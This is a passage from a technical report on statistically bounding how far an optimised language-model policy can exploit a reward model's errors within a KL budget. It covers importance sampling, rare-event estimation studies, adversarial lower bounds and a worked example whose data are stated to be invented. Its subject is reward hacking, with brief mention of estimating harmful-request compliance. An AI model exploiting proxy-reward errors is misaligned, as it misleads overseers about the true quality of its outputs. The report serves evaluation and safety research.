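The main danger of importance sampling is a stable estimate that is too low. Suppose the summariser makes two kinds of large error under the reference policy. One summary in 1,000 fabricates a result, and the proxy overrates it by 5.5 points. One in 2,000 reverses the article's conclusion, and the proxy overrates it by 6.5. At λ = 2.5, the fabrications contribute about 940 to M(λ) and the reversals about 5,700. The developers know about the fabrications and build a proposal that produces them half the time, but it produces a reversal only once in a million summaries.

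About 99.9% of samples of 1,000 labels contain no reversal. They give an estimate of M(λ) of about 940, with an apparent standard error of 3%, while the true value is about 6,600. At K = 2 and this λ, the calculated limit on the mean error is then 3.5 points instead of 4.3. The estimator is still unbiased because the other 0.1% of samples contain a reversal with a weight of 500 and give an estimate about 860 times too high. A sample of 1,000 labels from the reference policy would contain a reversal 39% of the time.

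*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves, for the simulation of safety-critical systems, that if the proposal covers only one of two important regions, the estimate concentrates on a value that can be far too low, while the measured relative error stays small. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) says the result looks exactly as if the set of failures were smaller than it is. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which the missed region has 84% of the probability of the covered one, and 1,000 draws almost certainly give an estimate 46% too low. The paper calls this arguably acceptable, since the order of magnitude is right. Missing a region is more serious when estimating an exponential mean, because a region with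 slightly larger error can contribute more to the mean than everything in the sample.

Mixing in the reference policy helps with errors that are not too rare. If half of 10,000 labels come from the reference policy, the sample contains a reversal 92% of the time. For an error with a probability of one in a million, the mixture is hardly better than the proposal alone.

### Experiments with known answers

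*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started this line of work for language models. Wu and Hilton studied how often a given token would be the top prediction of transformers with one, two and four layers on random inputs. To measure these probabilities directly, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They selected up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls, which is too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

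They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token, either by adjusting each input position separately or by running a Markov chain over whole inputs. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or outputs on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the event would occur under the fit, so it doesn't need inputs that produce the token. The better version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones.

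Importance sampling had the lower average loss at all three model sizes. But Wu and Hilton's loss is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they first rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that is defined for estimates of zero and needs no rescaling. The table shows the average losses for the four-layer model. Lower is better, and the two columns have different scales.

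| Method | Wu and Hilton | Parulekar and Liu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.48 | 380 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.92 | 707 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 2.16 | 47 |
| Activation extrapolation, Gaussian fit | 2.48 | not tested |
| Same constant for every token | 2.62 | not tested |
| Splitting in activation space | not tested | 28 |

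The order reverses because importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest events and returns zero. Parulekar and Liu also improved the recombination method by correcting a bug. Their loss in this column treats over- and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate, which is safer for a limit on proxy error.

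The last row is Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves a population of activations towards the event through a series of thresholds and multiplies the fractions that pass each one. They ran it five times on each of 264 tokens. In every setting, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 orders of magnitude, but the errors varied between tokens by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, so agreement between runs was not evidence of accuracy. They trace the worst underestimates to the assumed tail of the activations. On the hardest input distribution, estimates for 11 of the 12 tokens tested were at least a thousand times too low under a Gaussian assumption, and none were that low under the heaviest tail they tried. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

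Later work moved from random inputs to a model's own random outputs, which is closer to the case of proxy error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often each of five open models would comply with 313 harmful requests. The proposal is a version of the same model modified to comply more often. The researchers tuned one proposal per model on a tenth of the requests and used it for all of them. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough, whereas an ordinary sample of that size would miss such an event 95% of the time.

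The check is weaker for rare events. The brute-force estimates came from 10,000 outputs per request, and a sample of that size misses a one-in-10,000 event 37% of the time. The comparison also left out requests for which the event never occurred in the brute-force sample. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and the experiment could not check whether those are right.

Yang and colleagues built a test with more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model as the proposal and monitored the weights during training to keep it from concentrating on a few easy examples. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting training compute. With 128 samples per estimate,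 95% of repeated estimates were on average within 1.2 orders of magnitude. They note that the proposals in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* require examples of the harmful output. Their own method instead requires a differentiable score that leads towards the event, which an expert's judgement doesn't provide.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than a separate proposal. They generate many responses in parallel, pause at fixed points, copy the unfinished responses that look promising and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is unbiased even if the responses to copy are chosen badly. The same samples can be reused when the definition of the event changes, which for M(λ) would let the developers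 try another λ without new labels. However, if the responses to copy are chosen badly, the developers can still miss the errors that matter.

### From event probabilities to an exponential mean

All of these experiments estimate the probability of one event, whereas M(λ) depends on the probabilities of errors of every size:

M(λ) = λ ∫ exp(λt) · Pr(e > t) dt, over all t.

If every probability in this formula is too low by a factor c, Λ(λ) is too low by log c and the limit on the mean error is too low by (log c)/λ. For an error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, log c is 2.8 nats, so the summariser's limit is too low by 1.1 points at K = 2, where λ is 2.5, and by 0.55 points at K = 8, where λ is 5. Estimates this rough could still be useful at a large budget if they are as accurate at the error sizes that dominate M(λ).

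A proposal designed for one event doesn't ensure this. If the event is an error above 4 points, nearly all the errors it produces may be between 4 and 5, while M(5) comes mostly from errors of 7. The labels must also measure the size of the error, whereas a judge of harmfulness only has to answer yes or no. The experiments on a model's own random outputs hold the prompt fixed, but M(λ) is a mean over prompts too. If the worst errors come from a few articles, the developers also have to sample those articles more often and include that change in the weight.

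### What adversarial search can prove

Wu and Hilton point out that any method for finding failures can be turned into importance sampling to estimate their probability, as long as the method's sampling probabilities can be computed. Yang and colleagues stress that finding a failure does not by itself show how often it occurs.

It does give a lower bound. If the reference distribution produces a particular prompt and response with probability p and the error is e, then M(λ) is at least p·exp(λe), so

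Λ(λ) ≥ λe − log(1/p).

For a single long text this is usually worthless. The best text that Kwa and colleagues found in their search had a log-probability of about −1,340, and λe is only 25 for an error of 10 points at λ = 2.5. A whole family of texts can have a much higher probability than any one member. The change-of-measure inequality covers that case. For any policy g, however the developers found it,

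Λ(λ) ≥ λ·E_g[e] − KL(g‖π0).

Suppose the developers train an adversarial summariser to be overrated, and it reaches a mean error of 4 points at a divergence of 5 nats. Then Λ(2.5) is at least 5, while Gaussian errors with σ = 0.8 would give 2. The example also shows directly that any valid limit on mean error for a budget of 5 nats or more must be at least 4 points. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a related "propensity bound", a lower bound computed from a separate proposal model. The research lab Transluce uses this bound to reward agents that search for rare behaviours.

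Importance sampling also gives a lower bound, even if the proposal misses some kinds of error. The terms are never negative and missing outputs can only lower their mean, so Markov's inequality applies as it did for the plug-in estimate. In the example with fabrications and reversals, the estimate is 940, whose logarithm is 6.8, so Λ(2.5) is at least 3.8 with 95% confidence.

No search gives an upper bound. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, yet such inputs exist, and their probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. No amount of adversarial search would find a proxy error with a trigger of that kind.

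### Labelling the optimised policy

Developers who have already trained the optimised policy can skip M(λ) and estimate E_π[e] as an ordinary mean by labelling that policy's outputs. With 1,000 labels, a standard deviation of 0.8 and errors between −10 and 10, Maurer and Pontil's bound puts the mean error at most 0.24 points above the sample average with 95% confidence. Using M(λ) gave a limit of 3.4 points from 10,000 labels. If the worst summary deserves a score of −90, the margin with 1,000 labels is still about 1 point, compared with a limit of about 32 points using M(λ). An error that the policy makes too rarely to appear in the sample adds little to the mean, and no later optimisation will make it more frequent.

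The result applies only to the policy that produced the outputs. Another policy within the same KL budget may exploit proxy errors that this one does not, so a new training run or another checkpoint needs new labels. If the developers label 20 checkpoints and release the best, they also have to correct for that selection, as they do when choosing λ. They can collect these labels only after training, so they can't use them to set the budget in advance or to rule out a bad policy before training it.

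Sampling from the optimised policy may make the labels less reliable, because it concentrates the expert's effort on the outputs most likely to mislead them. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people accepted a larger share of a model's wrong answers after the model was trained on a proxy reward.

These labels can still serve as an importance sample. The policy that maximises the mean proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence is proportional to π0·exp(R/β), which is the reference policy tilted by the proxy reward. A policy trained this way therefore approximates the proposal guided by high proxy scores, and its probabilities can be used to compute the weights. The developers can reuse its labels to estimate M(λ), or to estimate the mean error of a later checkpoint if that checkpoint is close enough to keep the weights moderate.

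## A worked calculation from labels to a bound

The data in this section are invented. Developers have a model that answers factual questions. The true reward of an answer is the share of its claims that an expert finds correct, and the proxy reward is a reward model's prediction of that share. Both lie between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed B = 1. The developers draw 10,000 prompts independently from the questions users ask, sample one response to each from the reference policy, and have an expert label every response. The errors have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.40. Their histogram looks Gaussian, and the maximum is about what a Gaussian sample of this size would give.

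The developers want a limit on the mean error for two KL budgets, K = 2 and K = 10. For best-of-n sampling, these correspond to about 19 and 60,000 draws, by the upper bound log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this bound can be very loose. If a model has two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the developers take. Overstating K loosens the limit on the error but leaves it valid. The paper also finds that fewer than 1,000 draws (under 5.9 nats) are enough for a very good trade-off between quality and divergence, so K = 10 is a large budget.

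### The limit at K = 2

If the developers assume a Gaussian tail, the limit is σ√(2K) = 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, at λ = 20. The plug-in bound is also about 0.20.

If they assume only the cap and a known variance of 0.01, they can use Bennett's inequality. Its worst case is an error of 1 in one output out of 101 and −0.01 in all others. At λ = 4.9 this distribution has a moment-generating function of about 2.27, whose logarithm is 0.82, and the limit is

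(0.82 + 2)/4.9 = 0.58.

A policy that attains it makes the error of 1 in 58% of its answers.

The variance is not actually known. The inequality of Maurer and Pontil gives an upper bound on the standard deviation. The errors range from −1 to 1, so the added term has a factor of 2:

0.1 + 2·√(2 × 3.0/9,999) = 0.149.

With this value in Bennett's inequality, one output in 46 has an error of 1 in the worst case, and the limit rises to 0.68. If the developers split the 5% between this bound and one on the mean error, the limit rises to 0.69.

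The betting bound from the earlier section on confidence bounds gives a much tighter limit with the same cap. The developers can use a rough guess at σ to choose λ = 7.5 before labelling. The average of exp(λe) is then 1.32, and the bound adds 3.0/10,000 of exp(7.5), or 0.54. The logarithm of the sum is 0.62, so the limit is (0.62 + 2)/7.5 = 0.35. This limit is tighter because the sample contains no large errors, which Bennett's inequality does not take into account.

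Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality to derive the same limit that Hoeffding's inequality gives. In this example the limit is 2, which is twice the cap. The limit is below the cap only for budgets under 0.5 nats.

To see how far a better method could lower these figures, suppose that the reference policy has an error of 1 with probability 3 in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 misses this error 5% of the time, and a policy with a budget of 2 nats can make the error in 32% of its answers. So 0.32 is about the lowest limit that a 95% rule can return for every sample without a large error.

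This floor includes only the unseen error. A policy that also exploits the ordinary errors reaches 0.35, which is the betting bound. A rule could return less than 0.35 for some clean samples, but by the mixture argument with probability 1/n, it must return at least 0.31 in 86% of samples. Developers who assume only the cap therefore can't get a bound much lower than the betting bound from these labels.

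| Route | Assumption | K = 2 | K = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in bound | none, and no guarantee | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian tail | Gaussian errors, σ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Betting bound | cap | 0.35 | 1 |
| Bennett, known variance | cap and σ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Bennett, 95% bound on σ | cap | 0.68 | 1 |
| Cap alone | cap | 1 | 1 |
| *Floor from an unseen error* | *cap* | *0.32* | *1* |

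### The same labels at K = 10

The Gaussian formula now gives 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. At the best λ, half of M(λ) comes from errors above 0.45. Under the Gaussian assumption, one output in 260,000 has an error that large, and a sample of 10,000 has a 4% chance of containing one. The plug-in bound is the largest labelled error, 0.40, because the budget exceeds log n = 9.2. Since the sample contains no error above 0.40, the closeness of the two figures is no reason to trust either.

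The cap and the variance together give a bound of 1, which is the cap itself. In Bennett's worst case, a policy can have an error of 1 on every answer with only log 101 = 4.6 nats of KL divergence, or 3.8 nats if the developers use the upper bound on σ. The betting bound is also 1.

A better inequality would not help. Because the budget exceeds log n, the argument of McAllester and Stratos implies that any valid 95% limit assuming only the cap must equal 1 in at least 86% of samples. Developers who want to report 0.45 have to justify the Gaussian tail using something other than these labels.

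### The cost of lowering the limit

Suppose the developers want the floor from an unseen error to be at most t. Write q = t/B for the share of answers in which the policy may then make the error, and H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). For a rare error, the budget equation from the mixture argument becomes q·log(1/p) − H(q) = K. Solving for p and setting it equal to 3/n gives the number of labels:

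n ≈ 3·exp((K + H(q))/q).

The target is in the denominator of the exponent, so the number of labels grows extremely fast as the target falls.

| Target for the floor | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 110 | 640 | 18,000 |
| 0.2 | 430 | 5,400 | 810,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 1.7 million | 38 billion |

Lowering the floor from 0.32 to 0.1 at K = 2 takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ labels. At an hour per label and 2,000 hours a year, one expert would need 19 million years to produce them. At K = 10 the floor stays at the cap until the developers have 66,000 labels, and it falls to the Gaussian figure of 0.45 only with about 60 billion.

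Other changes worsen the result far less. Each row below changes one thing about the original calculation at K = 2 and uses the best λ for the betting bound.

| Change | Gaussian tail | Betting bound | Floor from an unseen error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 labels | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| σ = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| K = 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| K = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
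| B = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Halving the budget or the cap lowers the guaranteed limit more than collecting a hundred times as many labels would. A smaller budget also restricts how much the policy can improve, so the developers give up some true reward. To lower the cap to 0.5, they have to show that the proxy can't overrate any answer by more than that. The sample contains an error of 0.40, so no valid cap can be lower unless they change the proxy. Even a cap of 0.40 would leave the floor at 0.13.

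In the row for σ = 0.05, the reward model is twice as accurate on typical answers, which halves the Gaussian figure but barely changes the guaranteed limit, since that limit depends mostly on answers nobody has seen. Training labels also have diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained ten 0.6-billion-parameter reward models on different numbers of comparisons, M, and measured how much best-of-N sampling could raise the gold model's reward. The best gain followed a + b√(log M), with a and b fitted to the data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) only from 3.0 to 3.7.

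Committing to one optimisation method also tightens the bound, as with best-of-16 earlier. With 5.9 nats, some policy could make the unseen error in 79% of its answers, but best-of-1,000 can make it in at most 26%.

### What a reported bound should state

The number 0.35 means little without the details behind it. For this data set, an adequate report would contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
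| --- | --- |
| KL budget, and how the developers measured it | 2 nats, from the formula for best-of-19 |
| Sampling unit | the prompt: 10,000 independent prompts, one response each |
| Share of outputs without a label | none |
| λ, and how the developers chose it | 7.5, before labelling |
| Share of the largest term in the sum | 0.15% |
| Source of the cap | both rewards lie between 0 and 1 by definition |
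| Confidence level | 95% |
| Assumption that carries the result | the cap |

Developers can easily get the KL budget wrong when they estimate it from samples. Training code often clips the log ratio between the two policies, and Tang and colleagues show that the resulting error does not disappear with more data. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers have a log ratio of 100 and the rest are each 5% less likely than before. The divergence is about 5 nats, but clipping the log ratio at 10 gives an estimate of 0.45. Wahi warns that when developers optimise a system by rewriting its prompt, limiting the number of edits doesn't limit the divergence, since one line can change behaviour substantially.

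The sampling unit matters because benchmark prompts often come in families. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates an effective sample size by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the mean family size and ρ is the correlation within families. If the 10,000 prompts were 400 templates with 25 paraphrases each and ρ were 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 2,900. Using 2,900 in the betting bound raises the limit from 0.35 to 0.41. The paper calls this kind of substitution a first-order heuristic, and adds that almost no published evaluation reports the sampling unit together with ρ or the effective sample size.

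A limit for all users may also be too low for some groups. Drug safety researchers apply the rule of three to subgroups by age and sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 500 of the 10,000 prompts are medical, an unseen error can have a probability of 3 in 500 on medical prompts. For a policy that answers only medical prompts, the floor at K = 2 is 0.53.

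Missing labels raise the bound even more. If the expert had been unable to label 100 of the 10,000 answers and the developers recorded each as an error of 1, even the plug-in bound would rise from 0.20 to 0.59.

The choice of λ affects both the bound and its validity. If the developers had fixed λ = 20, the best value for Gaussian errors, the betting bound would be 0.69. If they choose the best of 20 values after seeing the labels and apply the necessary correction, the bound is about 0.38.

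If the largest term makes up much of the sum, the plug-in estimate may be unreliable. In this sample, that term's share is 4% at λ = 20. Another check is to compare the estimate with one from part of the data. Ragone and Bouchet compared estimates from 284 and 1,000 years of simulated climate, and the estimate from the shorter run was clearly wrong at large λ.

A cap needs a justification that doesn't come from the sample. If the developers rounded the largest labelled error up to 0.5 and used that as the cap, the betting bound would fall to 0.22, but they would have no basis for claiming 95% confidence in it.

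Developers therefore need to state a confidence level, but that is not enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, requires at least a measure of statistical uncertainty, with the confidence level for any interval. Developers who assume Gaussian errors can easily meet that requirement. With 10,000 labels, they can estimate the mean and standard deviation so precisely that the upper 95% limit on their figure of 0.20 stays below 0.21. But if three in every 10,000 answers have an error of 1, the true limit is 0.35, and one in twenty samples of that size would contain none of those answers.
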